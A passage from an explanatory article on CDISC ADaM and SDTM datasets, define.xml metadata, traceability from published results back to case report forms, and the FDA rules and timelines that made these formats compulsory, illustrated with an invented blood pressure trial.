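ADaM handles incomplete dates similarly. A program can't count the days from an SDTM date that lacks a day, such as 2025-04. The sponsor can fill in the missing parts in the ADaM dataset and add a flag: D if only the day is a guess, M if the month and day are, and Y if the whole date is. The FDA wants sponsors to do this only for dates required by the statistical analysis plan, which sets out the trial's calculations. It also wants them to keep the original SDTM date in the ADaM dataset, so a reviewer can see what the patient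 reported.

### Counting side effects

Side effects don't fit the basic data structure well, because analysts usually want to count the patients who had a problem, and there may be no measurement to average. CDISC has a separate occurrence data structure for this, which has no PARAM or AVAL. CDISC's guide, which PHUSE quotes, defines occurrence analysis as counting the subjects who have a given record or term, and mentions medicines and medical history as other uses. According to *ADaM Metadata*, the adverse events dataset, ADAE, has "one record per subject per adverse event".

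The invented trial's ADAE might contain these rows:

| USUBJID | TRTA | AEDECOD | ASTDT | TRTEMFL | AOCCPFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP01-001 | Drug | Headache | 2025-04-20 | Y | Y |
| BP01-001 | Drug | Headache | 2025-05-11 | Y | |
| BP01-002 | Drug | Dizziness | 2025-04-30 | Y | Y |
| BP01-004 | Placebo | Headache | 2025-04-02 | | |

TRTA is the actual treatment, AEDECOD is the coded term, and ASTDT is the start date. TRTEMFL marks problems that began or got worse after treatment started. AOCCPFL marks a patient's first such record of each term, so patient 001, who had two headaches, is counted once for headache.

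The table lists three headaches, but only one patient had a headache that counts. Patient 004's headache is excluded because it began a week before the first dose of placebo. The published figure would be one of three patients on the drug and none of three on placebo. The number of patients in each group comes from ADSL, since patients without side effects have no rows in ADAE.

Minjoe and Widel have this type of table in mind when they object to "one proc away". A statistician is likely to need one procedure to count patients by body system, another to count them by specific term and a third for the percentages. A sponsor may also split the adverse events data into several datasets. PHUSE's *Data Submission* (2025) finds no guidance against this, but warns that a reviewer may expect a single dataset and that the sponsor may then have to build one.

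### Analyses that need another layout

The FDA says that ADaM generally helps its reviewers but doesn't always arrange the data for every analysis they need, such as analyses of several outcomes at once or correlations between them. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether the patients with the largest fall in systolic pressure also had the largest fall in diastolic pressure, the lower of the two numbers. The basic data structure puts the two changes in separate rows of the same column. A procedure that compares them needs them in separate columns of the same row, so somebody has to rearrange the dataset first. The FDA advises sponsors to supplement their ADaM datasets where necessary, after talking to the division that will review the drug.

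A sponsor can send a dataset with such a layout and still call it ADaM, because CDISC has a class called "ADaM Other" for datasets outside the standard structures. Minjoe and Widel regard ADaM's five principles as more important than its detailed rules. These principles require the data to be clear, traceable to SDTM, usable in common software, ready for analysis and accompanied by metadata. But if a rearranged dataset still has a PARAM column, a checking program may classify it as the basic data structure and report that AVAL is missing.

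*ADaM Conformance Rules* (Ghazaryan, 2025) describes a case where following the rules makes the data harder to read. Some analyses measure change from the nadir, the lowest value a patient has reached so far, as when a cancer trial judges a tumor's growth against its smallest size. The sponsor can follow the rules by adding a second set of rows that treats the nadir as another kind of baseline, which roughly doubles the dataset. Adding a few columns instead would be easier for a reviewer to follow, but it breaks a rule, so the sponsor has to justify it.

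CDISC may deal with this in ADaM 3.0. The current model, version 2.1, dates from December 2009, although CDISC has updated its implementation guide since then. Ghazaryan expected version 3.0 to allow a qualifier column for parameters. Some of CDISC's cancer guides already use one, though the current rules don't allow it. The standard's developers have also proposed a dataset with a row for each time a patient takes part, because people who enroll twice cause the same problem in ADSL as in SDTM's demographics domain.

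The FDA assessed ADaM 3.0 and its implementation guide in 2025. But its *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program Action Plan* (2026), dated June 26, doesn't mention the new version and records no change to the Data Standards Catalog in the first three months of the year. Since the agency must give at least a year's notice, sponsors are unlikely to have to use ADaM 3.0 before the second half of 2027.

### Choices inside the numbers

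The values in a column such as CHG (change from baseline) depend on what the sponsor chose as the baseline. Barrick and Troxell give the example of a patient whose clinic took two blood samples on the day of the baseline visit, with LDL cholesterol results of 3.04 and 4.10 mmol/L. The baseline could be the last value before treatment, 4.10, or the average of the two, 3.57.

| Definition of baseline | BASE | Change at week 2 | Change at week 4 | Change at week 8 |
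|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value before treatment | 4.10 | −0.63 | +0.15 | +1.00 |
| Average at the baseline visit | 3.57 | −0.10 | +0.68 | +1.53 |

At week 4, the rise is more than four times as large under the second definition. At week 2, the patient has improved noticeably under one definition and hardly changed under the other. Both definitions are reasonable, and a sponsor that picked one after seeing which made the drug look better could produce the same dataset as a sponsor that chose it in advance.

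ADaM has a column for the definition of baseline, BASETYPE, but sponsors must fill it in only if the dataset uses more than one definition for the same parameter. A sponsor that uses only the last value can leave BASETYPE blank, and then nothing in the dataset marks the baseline as open to dispute. In Barrick and Troxell's layout, the unused value of 3.04 remains as an ordinary row, so a reviewer who thinks to look for it can recalculate the changes from baseline.

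Other choices happen before the data reach SDTM. The laboratory in this example calculated LDL cholesterol from total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and triglycerides instead of measuring it directly, and SDTM stored the result like any other. A reviewer who wanted to try a different formula would need those three measurements too.

Automated checks don't catch this kind of problem. Version 5.0 of CDISC's ADaM conformance rules has 1,000 rules, according to Ghazaryan, but they cover only what a program can test against the implementation guide, so a dataset can pass them without matching the statistical analysis plan. Someone has to read the plan and compare it with what the sponsor did to find out whether the sponsor changed its definition of baseline. Minjoe and Widel mention a conference talk in which the speaker called data that pass every check a possible red flag, because real trials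 tend to leave some imperfections.

The sponsor's programs are the most direct evidence of how it calculated a value. In the cholesterol example, the code that creates the dataset would select the last reading before treatment. The FDA asks sponsors for the source code that creates all the ADaM datasets, and for the code behind the tables and figures for the primary and secondary efficacy analyses. It also asks for the code behind any additional results in the clinical studies section of the drug's label.

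Sponsors should submit the code as plain text, and the FDA tells them not to send files with Windows executable extensions such as .exe. They should also state which software version and operating system they used. Reviewers may have to recreate that setup to run the code, so the R Consortium's *Analysis Data Reviewer's Guide* includes a section on installing and configuring R, a free statistical language.

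FDA staff sometimes want more than the written advice requires. PHUSE reports that the FDA asked one sponsor for a table of the results from its main trials, with links to the program and datasets behind each result. But the standing request for code doesn't cover most safety tables. A reviewer checking how many patients had headaches would get the program that built ADAE and might still have to write the program that counts the patients.

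## How define files and traceability link results to records

The FDA's file format allows a column name of up to 8 characters and a label of up to 40. These limits fit "CHG" and "Change from Baseline" in the invented blood pressure trial, but leave no room for the formula, the rule for choosing the baseline or the page of the form where the investigator wrote 138. Sponsors put these details in the define file, usually named define.xml. The FDA calls it "arguably the most important part of the electronic dataset submission" and lists insufficient documentation in it as a common deficiency.

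### Inside the define file

A sponsor sends one define file for its SDTM datasets and another for its ADaM datasets. Both are in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information with tags in angle brackets. A program can read the tags directly, and a style sheet in the same folder turns the file into a web page for the reviewer. CDISC's first specification for the file, the *CRT DD Specification*, dates from 2005. Sponsors could still describe their datasets in a PDF until version 2.0 of the standard, according to PHUSE's *What is the Define File?*. A program can't easily compare a PDF with the datasets it describes.

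Accounts differ on which version of Define-XML sponsors must use. Quick describes version 2.1 as required for submissions after March 15, 2023. According to Cytel's *It's Time to Move, Time to Move to Define-XML 2.1* (2023), the FDA only recommended 2.1 for studies starting from that date and still accepted 2.0. The December 2025 Conformance Guide supports Cytel's account, since it states a strong preference for "version 2.0 or later".

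The file first describes each dataset. For the vital signs domain, it would describe each row as one measurement of one patient, then list the columns. In version 2.1, the sponsor also names the standard behind each dataset. Quick gives an example from the pandemic, when the FDA wanted extra details about patients' visits. Some sponsors used the newer layout for the subject visits domain and kept guide 3.3 for everything else. A program that checked every dataset against 3.3 would report the extra columns as errors.

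Version 2.1 also lets sponsors mark a dataset or column as having no data. Cytel notes that CDISC previously advised sponsors to leave an empty dataset out of both the submission and the define file. So a reviewer who found no dataset of patients' other medicines had to check the case report form to learn whether anyone had asked about them.

Each column's definition gives its name, label, data type and length. If the column's values come from a fixed set, the definition points to a code list of the permitted values and their meanings. Sponsors can add their own terms to some of CDISC's lists, and the web page marks each addition with an asterisk, as Certara's *Define-XML Frequently Asked Questions* explains.

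CDISC guidance quoted by PHUSE lets the sponsor include in a code list either every value the form allowed or only the values in the data. Suppose investigators could rate side effects as mild, moderate or severe, and they only ever chose mild. Listing all three ratings is more useful to a reviewer, because a list containing only "mild" looks the same whether the side effects were all mild or the form offered no other choice.

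Here is how the define file might describe CHG in the invented trial, slightly shortened:

```
<ItemRef ItemOID="IT.ADVS.CHG" Mandatory="No" MethodOID="MT.CHG"/>

<ItemDef OID="IT.ADVS.CHG" Name="CHG" DataType="integer" Length="3">
  <Description>
    <TranslatedText xml:lang="en">Change from Baseline</TranslatedText>
  </Description>
  <def:Origin Type="Derived" Source="Sponsor"/>
</ItemDef>

<MethodDef OID="MT.CHG" Name="Change from baseline" Type="Computation">
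  <Description>
    <TranslatedText xml:lang="en">
      AVAL minus BASE. Blank on the baseline row.
    </TranslatedText>
  </Description>
</MethodDef>
```

The first line belongs to the definition of the ADVS dataset and points to the two blocks below it. The ItemDef block describes the column, and the MethodDef block gives the sponsor's method for calculating it. The identifiers, such as MT.CHG, only connect the parts. On the web page, the reviewer sees a row for CHG with its label, origin and method.

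### Origins and methods

The origin shows how a value got into the dataset. In version 2.1 it usually has two parts, a type and a source. These are the origins of some columns that the invented trial might have, following Cytel's account of the categories:

| Column | Example | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSORRES, original result | 138 | Collected | Investigator |
| LBORRES, blood test result | 5.0 | Collected | Vendor |
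| AEDECOD, coded side effect | Headache | Assigned | Vendor |
| VSTESTCD, test code | SYSBP | Assigned | Sponsor |
| VSPOS, patient's position | SITTING | Protocol | Sponsor |
| CHG, change from baseline | −12 | Derived | Sponsor |
| VSSEQ, as copied into ADVS | 3 | Predecessor | none needed |

"Vendor" means an outside firm, such as a central laboratory or a coding company. "Predecessor" means the sponsor copied the column from another dataset.

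A value's origin can change how much weight it deserves. If the protocol tells investigators to measure everyone sitting down, the sponsor can enter SITTING on every row even if no one recorded the patients' positions. The column then shows only what the protocol required, so a reviewer can't use it to check whether a clinic measured its patients standing.

Define-XML 2.0 used a single "Assigned" category for both an outside committee's verdict on an outcome and a label the sponsor chose itself. Version 2.1 separates them by source. In a dispute like the one over sudden deaths in the Anturane trial, a reviewer could see who had applied a label, but not whether the label was correct.

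Derived columns need a method, and writing one precisely is harder than it looks. StudySAS's *Five Define.xml Phrases That Sound Fine, But Trigger Review Questions* (2026), from a blog for statistical programmers, criticizes the common phrase "last non-missing value prior to treatment". The phrase leaves unclear whether a reading from the day of the first dose counts, what to do if nobody recorded the time, whether unscheduled visits count, and how to choose between two readings that both qualify.

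The invented trial has this problem. Patient 001's baseline reading and first dose are both dated April 7, and the dataset has no times. A reviewer who took "prior" to mean an earlier day would find no baseline for this patient, and so no change to analyze. A usable method would specify that day 1 readings count because the protocol requires investigators to take them before the first dose. StudySAS's *A Define.xml Review Checklist I Actually Use Before Submission* (2026) gives a fuller example, which starts with the "chronologically latest non-missing result" before first exposure and then covers the exceptions.

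Some methods are too long for the define file. Pinnacle 21, a company that makes checking software, says in its *Do's and Don'ts of Define.xml Webinar Q&A* that no rule stops a sponsor from putting them in a reviewer's guide. CDISC's sample submission puts complex algorithms in a separate PDF.

### Columns with more than one meaning

A column that holds different kinds of values needs more than one definition. If the sponsor added body weight to ADVS, CHG would contain whole numbers for blood pressure and decimals for weight, and the integer definition above would be wrong for the weight rows.

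Value-level metadata solves this by defining different rows of the same column separately. The define file states a condition, such as PARAMCD = "WEIGHT", and describes the values in rows that meet it. In the SDTM vital signs domain, the weight rows can have their own method, which multiplies pounds by 0.4536. A reviewer can use it to confirm that patient 001's 176 pounds became 79.8 kilograms.

Formedix's *Define 2.0 What's New* explains that the first version of the standard relied on convention to show which column a list of values described, and that different organizations interpreted the convention in incompatible ways. Version 2.0 made the link between the list and its column explicit.

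A column can also have several origins. In that case, Certara advises sponsors to leave the origin of the whole column blank and give one for each group of rows. A user of Pinnacle 21's forum had instead given an origin for the whole AVAL column but none for the groups within it, and the checking software reported both missing and mismatched origins.

Quick describes a case where these separate origins affect how a reviewer reads the data. In its specification for questionnaires in cancer trials, the FDA asks for a row for every unanswered question. If the collected data have no such rows, the sponsor must create them, although SDTM normally holds only collected data. The sponsor can flag the added rows and use value-level metadata to show that they are derived. Otherwise a reviewer might mistake them for data the patient or clinic recorded.

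### From a dataset to a published table

The define file so far explains the datasets but not the tables in the sponsor's report. Analysis results metadata, an optional addition to the ADaM define file, covers the last step. Baker (2018), in *Analysis Results Metadata*, explains that the idea had been part of ADaM for years, but that CDISC had no standard way to include it in a submission until 2015. For the −15.5 in the invented trial, the entry might contain this:

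| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Table in the report | Mean change in systolic pressure at week 8 |
| Reason | Specified in the statistical analysis plan |
| Purpose | Primary outcome measure |
| Dataset and column | ADVS, CHG |
| Rows | ITTFL="Y", PARAMCD="SYSBP", AVISIT="WEEK 8", DTYPE="", ANL01FL="Y" |
| Method | Mean of CHG for each planned treatment |
| Program | t_sbp_wk8.sas |

SAS reproduces a similar list of recommended contents, apparently from Japan's drug regulator. That list also includes an extract from the analysis program.

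The row conditions are probably the most useful part. Without them, a reviewer who got a different mean would have to guess whether the sponsor used another population, included carried-forward values or picked a different reading for week 8. The reason given for the analysis also matters. NCI's *Define-XML Terminology* (2020) sets out CDISC's fixed list of reasons, which lets a sponsor mark an analysis as specified in the protocol or the analysis plan, or as driven by the data. The reviewer can check that entry against the dated plan.

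Sponsors usually supply this metadata only for selected analyses. Version 2.1 of the define standard still treats it as a separate extension, according to Cytel. CDISC has since developed a broader model for storing results, partly because sponsors often present results in PDF reports that are hard to navigate. But the *Analysis Results Standard Document* states that the new model doesn't replace the define file's metadata, which meets a regulatory need.

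### The annotated form and the reviewer's guides

The annotated case report form is a blank copy of the form with the name of an SDTM column written beside each box. In the invented trial, the box for systolic pressure might have the note "VSORRES when VSTESTCD = SYSBP". The FDA wants the annotated form as a PDF, preferably when the sponsor submits the protocol, before there are any results.

The define file can give the page of the case report form where a value was collected, but it doesn't reproduce the question. The annotated form shows the question's wording, the choices offered and the order of the boxes. A reviewer who finds few reports of dizziness can check whether the form asked about dizziness or left a blank line for "other problems". The annotated form also shows what is missing from the datasets. If the form asked about coffee and the sponsor left the answers out of the datasets,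 the FDA wants "NOT SUBMITTED" beside that box and an explanation in a reviewer's guide.

Some data never appear on a form. PHUSE says sponsors should annotate the screens of electronic patient questionnaires and add them at the end, but needn't mock up a page for central laboratory results. The protocol's list of tests is enough to show what the laboratory measured.

The two reviewer's guides are also PDFs, one for the SDTM datasets and one for ADaM. The FDA recommends both, and sponsors commonly follow PHUSE's templates. Sponsors use the guides to explain matters that involve several datasets or need a reason, since these don't fit well in the definition of a single column. In the SDTM guide, a sponsor would explain where it put a committee's judgments on outcomes, why it created a custom domain, and which errors flagged by the checking software it couldn't fix.

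Quick shows how the define file and the guide can together document people who enroll twice in the same trial. The define file describes how the sponsor filled each column of the extra dataset. The guide states whether that dataset contains every enrollment or only the additional ones, and includes a table linking the different patient numbers assigned to each person. A reviewer needs both documents to avoid counting one person as two.

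The ADaM guide gives context for the analysis datasets and summarizes their conformance problems. It repeats some information from the protocol, the analysis plan and the study report so that a reviewer has one place to start. In the invented trial, it could explain why the main analysis leaves out patient 003 while a secondary analysis carries the week 4 reading forward.

Each additional document can introduce a contradiction. For example, the MedDRA version can appear in the datasets, the define file, the reviewer's guide and the study report, and Quick warns that discrepancies can raise doubts about data quality and delay the review. The FDA therefore asks sponsors who replace an SDTM dataset to submit a new define file and guide covering all of the SDTM datasets. PHUSE reports that, as an exception, the FDA has occasionally accepted additional analysis datasets without a define file.

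### Following −15.5 back to the clinic

Traceability is the ability to follow a reported result back to the collected record. The FDA wants its reviewers to see how the sponsor built each analysis dataset, which observations went into a calculation, and how the sponsor arrived at a p-value. The agency warns that the review may be compromised if they can't.

A table in the invented trial's report shows a mean change of −15.5 in the drug group, from two patients. The analysis results metadata lists the source of that number, the CHG column of ADVS, and the conditions for choosing rows. The two drug rows that meet those conditions have changes of −12 and −19, which average −15.5. If the sponsor left this metadata out, the reviewer could find the same conditions in the program for the table, since sponsors send the programs for the main efficacy results.

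ADSL lists three patients in the drug group, but one of them, patient 003, has no actual week 8 reading in ADVS. The reviewer also has to find out why. The subject visits domain should give the reason, and the ADaM reviewer's guide should explain how the analysis treats missing readings.

Next, the reviewer checks the ADaM define file to see how the −12 for patient 001 was calculated, and finds the formula AVAL − BASE. The row has an AVAL of 138 and a BASE of 150, so the subtraction is right. The define file also shows that AVAL came from VSSTRESN in the vital signs domain. That domain has several rows for patient 001, but ADVS includes their VSSEQ numbers, which trace the 138 to row 3 and the 150 to row 1.

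Row 3 is dated June 2, 2025 and has a reading of 138 mmHg. According to the SDTM define file, the standardized blood pressure is the same as the original, and the investigator collected the original on, say, page 12 of the form. Page 12 of the annotated form shows the box for systolic pressure at week 8.

The trail inside the application usually ends there, because the annotated form is blank. Patient 001 neither died nor dropped out, so the sponsor didn't have to send the completed form. The FDA would have to request that form, or have an inspector look at it in the clinic, to see the 138 written on it.

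### Rules and row numbers

That search used two kinds of traceability. The formula for CHG came from the metadata and applies to every patient. The VSSEQ numbers are in the data, and each identifies a particular reading. CDISC calls the first kind metadata traceability and the second data-point traceability.

The difference matters when a patient has several possible readings, such as those from days 50 and 61, which could both count as week 8. A reviewer who had only the rule, to use the reading closest to day 57, would have to reapply it to work out which reading the sponsor chose. With VSSEQ in the row, the reviewer can see the choice and check it against the rule. If a bug in the sponsor's program picked day 50, the stated rule would still be correct, and the reviewer could find the mistake only from the row number.

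For this reason, the FDA asks sponsors to keep in each ADaM dataset all the SDTM columns they used to derive its values, when practical. PHUSE adds that a copied column should keep its original attributes, apart from its length, so that the reviewer can recognize it. Row numbers don't always identify a value's source, though. The average of three readings has no single source row, so the reviewer needs the method as well as the three readings.

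A program can follow row numbers by itself, but methods are harder because sponsors usually write them in English. A program can find "AVAL minus BASE" in the define file but may not be able to carry it out. Applied Clinical Trials (2017) described a proposed extension called Trace-XML, which would record the connections between forms, columns and calculations and draw them as a graph. The existing standards already described most of the items in the graph, and Trace-XML would have added the links between a column and its sources.

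### When the formats come after the study

The trail from −15.5 works because the sponsor made ADVS from the SDTM datasets and the published table from ADVS. Many older trials used a company's own layouts, and a sponsor that wants to submit one in the current formats has to convert it. The FDA says that, in its reviewers' experience, traceability is among the most problematic parts of any conversion. The Conformance Guide discusses three ways of doing it, which leave the datasets connected like this:

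```
Formats planned in advance
  form -> SDTM -> ADaM -> result

SDTM only
  form -> old data -> old analysis data -> result
  old data -> SDTM

SDTM and ADaM converted independently
  form -> old data -> old analysis data -> result
  old data -> SDTM
  old analysis data -> ADaM

SDTM and ADaM converted in sequence
  form -> old data -> old analysis data -> result
  old data -> SDTM -> ADaM
```

In all three conversions, the published result still comes from the old analysis data. Suppose the blood pressure trial is old, and the sponsor's original program carried patient 003's week 4 reading forward to week 8. The published mean for the drug group would then be (−12 − 19 − 4) ÷ 3 = −11.7.

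If the sponsor converts only the collected data to SDTM, the reviewer can reproduce −11.7 from the old analysis dataset. But that dataset has a week 8 reading of 144 for patient 003, who has no week 8 reading in the SDTM vital signs domain. The old dataset has no VSSEQ to show that the 144 came from week 4. The annotated form may not help either, because its notes use the old column names unless someone has updated them.

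Converting the two sets independently produces what looks like a standard submission. The 144 now sits in a column called AVAL, and a reviewer would normally expect it to have come from SDTM, but it did not, so it still has no matching SDTM row. Any mistake in either conversion adds another mismatch. The Guide lists eight traceability problems for this method, compared with five for converting only SDTM and six for converting in sequence.

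Converting in sequence, by making SDTM first and then building ADaM from it, restores the link between the two, so every value in the new ADVS can have a VSSEQ. But the original report didn't use the new dataset, and the FDA's main concern with this method is the link from ADaM to the published tables. If the programmers didn't know that the old program carried readings forward, they would get −15.5 instead of the report's −11.7. The reviewer couldn't tell from the datasets whether the conversion had lost something or the original analysis was wrong.

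The FDA doesn't recommend any of the three. It asks sponsors to write a conversion plan and a report on the problems they had, and to put both in the SDTM reviewer's guide. If they also submit the old datasets, they should annotate the form twice, once with the old column names and once with the SDTM ones. A reviewer can then trace results through the old and new datasets side by side, which is slow but may be the only way to explain a difference like the one between −11.7 and −15.5.

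Documentation can't recover data that nobody recorded. If the old trial stored only the average of two readings, the sponsor can't recreate a separate row for each reading. If its forms used a different severity scale, someone has to decide which modern term matches each answer, long after the investigator who gave it has left the trial.

A sponsor that plans the formats first can avoid most of this. The FDA recommends deciding how to represent the data in SDTM before the study begins, and says that standardized collection forms make the data easier to trace. CDISC's standard for these forms, CDASH, makes their fields correspond to SDTM columns. The agency also asks for a study data standardization plan early in a drug's development, so that it can spot problems while the sponsor can still change the form, and suggests a diagram showing how data move from collection to submission. The sponsor's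 programmers can then save details such as VSSEQ as they go, when doing so takes almost no extra work.

### Checking the form itself

Suppose the investigator never measured patient 001 at week 8 and just wrote 138 on the form. The form would match the SDTM row, the SDTM row would match ADVS, and the mean would still be −15.5. A reviewer could follow the whole trail without finding anything wrong, because it covers only the steps from the completed form to the result.

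That is why the FDA also inspects trial sites. The inspectors work from line listings, which set out the data patient by patient. The FDA intends to fill some of these listings directly from the SDTM datasets once it has the tools. An inspector could then take the row for patient 001, with its visit date and reading, and look for the same reading in the patient's chart.

The chart might have no entry for June 2, or it might show a different number. But an investigator who invented a reading could also have written it in the chart. The inspector would then need other evidence, such as an appointment book showing that the patient never came in that day.

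## How the formats became compulsory

For its first twelve years, SDTM was optional for sponsors. The requirement that followed depends on when a study started, so a drug application may still combine trials that had to follow the standards with older ones that didn't.

### The voluntary years

From the late 1980s, some companies lent FDA reviewers computers loaded with their trial data, which was called a computer-assisted NDA. Reviewers no longer had to type in figures from microfiche, but they had to learn a different system for each company. In 1999 the FDA published guidance on sending applications as electronic files, with datasets in the SAS transport format (.xpt). SAS has published the format's specification, so other companies' software can read the files. The FDA still asks for every dataset in this format.

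Companies using the shared file format could still name and arrange the columns however they chose. CDISC, which began as a volunteer group in 1997 and became a non-profit in 2000, worked on standardizing the names and arrangement. In 2004 it released a standard layout called SDTM, and the FDA began accepting datasets in it.

Companies didn't have to use the standardized format, and many kept their own layouts. When the FDA announced a requirement in *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2014), it noted that sponsors had been sending both standardized and "legacy" (non-standard) data for many years.

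The FDA was still only encouraging the use of standard formats when it released draft guidance for drugs and medical devices on February 17, 2012. The guidance was intended to "promote the use of data standards" (Gaffney, 2012, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Standardizing Electronic Submission of Study Data*). Less than five months later, Congress gave the agency the power to make a format compulsory.

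### How Congress made guidance binding

A federal agency usually needs a regulation to create a new duty. It has to propose the regulation, take comments and publish a final text, and it must repeat the process to change it. Guidance is easier to revise, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), FDA guidance documents "do not legally bind the public or FDA", and a company may choose a different approach. Following an FDA guidance on SDTM would therefore normally have been optional.

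The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, signed on July 9, 2012, changed this for electronic formats by adding section 745A to the main drug law. Under section 745A(a), as printed in the U.S. Code, drug applications "shall be submitted in such electronic format as specified by the Secretary" in guidance. The Secretary heads the health department, which includes the FDA. Congress left the choice of format to the agency, without mentioning SDTM, CDISC or any file type. The agency had to let the public comment first, and the requirement could take effect no sooner than 24 months after the final guidance.

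The statute creates the obligation, and the guidance supplies the details. FDA guidance normally includes a paragraph saying that its contents are only recommendations. The study data guidance omits that paragraph because it would be inaccurate, as the current revision, *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2021), explains. Only the electronic format and the exemptions from it are binding. Older regulations had already given the FDA the right to patient-level data before Section 745A(a) was enacted.

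The FDA published a revised draft in February 2014. Gaffney (2014) warned companies in the headline of *FDA Tells Industry* to use the correct formats "or We Won't Approve Your Drug". The warning was fair, although the FDA can act before the approval stage by refusing to start the review. After three months of public comment, the agency clarified which applications the rule covered, confirmed that it applied to animal studies as well as human trials, and defined a study's start date. It issued the final version in December 2014.

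### Which studies the rule covers

The requirement to use standardized formats applies to studies that started from December 2016 for new drug applications (NDAs), abbreviated new drug applications (ANDAs) and certain biologics license applications (BLAs). For certain investigational new drug applications (INDs), it applies to studies that started from December 2017. It also covers later amendments, supplements and reports. The exempt BLAs and INDs are mainly for products that US law treats as biological products but that work as medical devices, such as tests for screening donated blood.

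FDA documents give different days in December. A companion guidance on the new law, FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2014), counts the 24 months from the day the final guidance appeared on the agency's website, which was December 17, 2014, according to Pinnacle 21 (2015). The official notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, on December 18. The study data guidance counts from that notice, so it gives December 18, 2016, while the Conformance Guide applies the rule to studies that started "after December 17, 2016".

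These two descriptions cover the same studies, because a trial that starts after December 17 starts on the 18th or later. The only ambiguous wording is in a 2018 notice, in which the FDA called December 17 itself the implementation date. That could be read as including a trial that began on the 17th, but the table of rejection criteria in the Conformance Guide exempts such a trial.

For this purpose, a clinical study starts on the earliest date when anyone who enrolled gave informed consent. In the invented blood pressure trial, the first patient began treatment on April 7, 2025. If that patient had been the first to sign the consent form, on March 12, the study would have started that day. Someone who signed earlier but never enrolled wouldn't count.

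The duty depends on when a study starts, so a company knows the rules while it can still design its forms around them. If it depended on the application date, a company might have to convert a trial it had finished years before. The FDA expects sponsors to choose the standards when they plan a study and to raise any difficulties by the end of phase 2, the stage of mid-sized trials before the large final ones. It generally considers the meeting just before a marketing application too late to start that discussion.

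Noncommercial INDs are exempt. These include applications from doctors who run their own studies of products not meant for sale, and requests to give an unapproved drug to a patient in an emergency. Congress excluded the emergency requests, which are a form of expanded access, and the FDA exempted the rest under its power to set exemptions. The 2014 guidance exempted "noncommercial products", which the FDA later changed to "noncommercial IND" for clarity. Researchers may still send standardized data.

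During the COVID-19 pandemic the FDA also relaxed the rule for animal studies, which have their own CDISC format, the Standard for Exchange of Nonclinical Data (SEND). To avoid delaying human trials of COVID-19 products, the agency let companies wait to send SEND datasets until they applied to market the products. It ended this exception in May 2023 but gave companies another 180 days to adjust.

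### How the Catalog changes versions

The guidance refers sponsors to the Data Standards Catalog, which lists the dates when support and any requirement begin and end for each version. "Supported" means the FDA has the processes and technology to receive, process, review and archive files in that version. The FDA encourages sponsors to use a new version as soon as it is supported, but the requirement comes later.

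When the FDA adopts a version of a data standard, it publishes a notice in the Federal Register. A waiting period begins on the next March 15, called the transition date, and lasts 12 months for an update to an existing standard or 24 months for a new standard. The version is compulsory only for studies that start after the waiting period ends.

The first row below applies this timetable to the move to version 3.4 of the SDTM implementation guide, which the FDA (2023) announced. The other rows are examples from the guidance:

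| Change | Notice published | Transition date | Requirement begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDTM guide 3.4 (update) | December 13, 2023 | March 15, 2024 | March 15, 2025 |
| Example of an update | April 6, 2022 | March 15, 2023 | March 15, 2024 |
| Example of a new standard | February 14, 2022 | March 15, 2022 | March 15, 2024 |
| Example of a new standard | September 5, 2022 | March 15, 2023 | March 15, 2025 |

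In the invented trial, the guide version would therefore depend on the date of the first consent form. The sponsor could still use guide 3.3 if the patient signed on March 12, 2025, but would need 3.4 if the patient signed on March 20, even though the first dose was on April 7 in both cases.

How much warning companies get depends on the time of year the notice is published. They have 25 months between the notice and the requirement in the February example, and more than 30 in the September example. For an update, the gap ranges from about one year to almost two.

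Under this timetable, SDTM 3.0 can't become compulsory before March 15, 2028. The FDA hadn't adopted it by March 15, 2026, so the transition date can't be earlier than March 15, 2027. The requirement would follow 12 months after that date, because the FDA counts a change from version 2.0 to 3.0 as an update. Trials often run for years, so the first applications that must use version 3.0 would arrive later still.

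Updates have a shorter wait because the FDA interprets the 24-month period in section 745A(a) as applying to new formats, not to revisions of formats companies already use. The agency can introduce small corrections, such as fixes to typographical errors, almost immediately.

The FDA retires old versions in a similar way. It set March 15, 2018 as the transition date for ending support of SDTM 1.2, then stopped supporting that version for studies starting after March 15, 2019. It dropped the first version of the define file more abruptly. According to FDAnews' *FDA Urges Drugmakers to Change to New Data Format*, the agency would no longer accept submissions using it after March 15, 2018. The 2014 guidance had warned companies of this without giving a date.

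Even the official dates can be confusing. One FDA notice set March 15, 2022 as the requirement date for both SDTM guide 3.3 and Define-XML 2.1 in marketing applications, yet the Conformance Guide still allows Define-XML 2.0. The same notice sets a date for "noncommercial INDs", which are exempt, so the FDA presumably meant commercial ones. A sponsor that finds such a conflict should check the current Catalog and ask the agency, because the binding guidance refers to the Catalog, not the Conformance Guide.

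### What a waiver can change

A sponsor can ask the FDA for a waiver to use a different version of a standard, usually one that the agency used to support. For example, a company whose trial began on March 20, 2025 could ask to use SDTM guide 3.3 because it had already built its systems around that version. But no waiver exempts a company from the standards altogether, so it couldn't submit the trial in its own layout.

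The sponsor applies by email and has to identify the requirement, explain why it needs the waiver and describe what it would send instead. The FDA wants the request while the company is planning the study, and no later than when it submits the protocol. The agency generally aims to reply within 30 days. A company that waits until its datasets are finished has lost most of the benefit, because it would have to convert them if the FDA refused.

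### Refusal and automatic rejection

The FDA may "refuse to file" an NDA or BLA, or "refuse to receive" a generic drug's ANDA, if the study data don't follow the standards required in the Catalog. The substantive review then doesn't begin, and the company has to correct the problem and submit again. The agency has discretion over data that don't conform, but it "will not" file or receive submissions that it can't process at all, unless they are exempt or have a waiver.

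Applications reach the FDA through an electronic gateway, in a standard folder structure called the electronic common technical document (eCTD). A program then automatically tests each submission against the technical rejection criteria. According to FDA slides, a submission that passes goes to the review division, and one that fails produces a rejection notice.

For study data, the program has four tests in the eCTD version that has been in use the longest. The FDA gives each one an error number:

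| Error | Problem |
|---|---|
| 1789 | A study has no study tagging file |
| 1734 | There is no ts.xpt file with the study's start date |
| 1735 | A standardized dataset or define file has the wrong tag |
| 1736 | A required demographics dataset, subject-level analysis dataset or define file is missing |

A study tagging file lists a study's documents and labels each one by type. The program needs these labels to distinguish, for instance, an SDTM dataset from an ADaM dataset. In the newer eCTD version 4.0, keywords replace the tagging file and the errors are numbered differently, but the checks are similar.

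The file ts.xpt contains the trial summary dataset. For the invented trial, the row that matters here would look like this:

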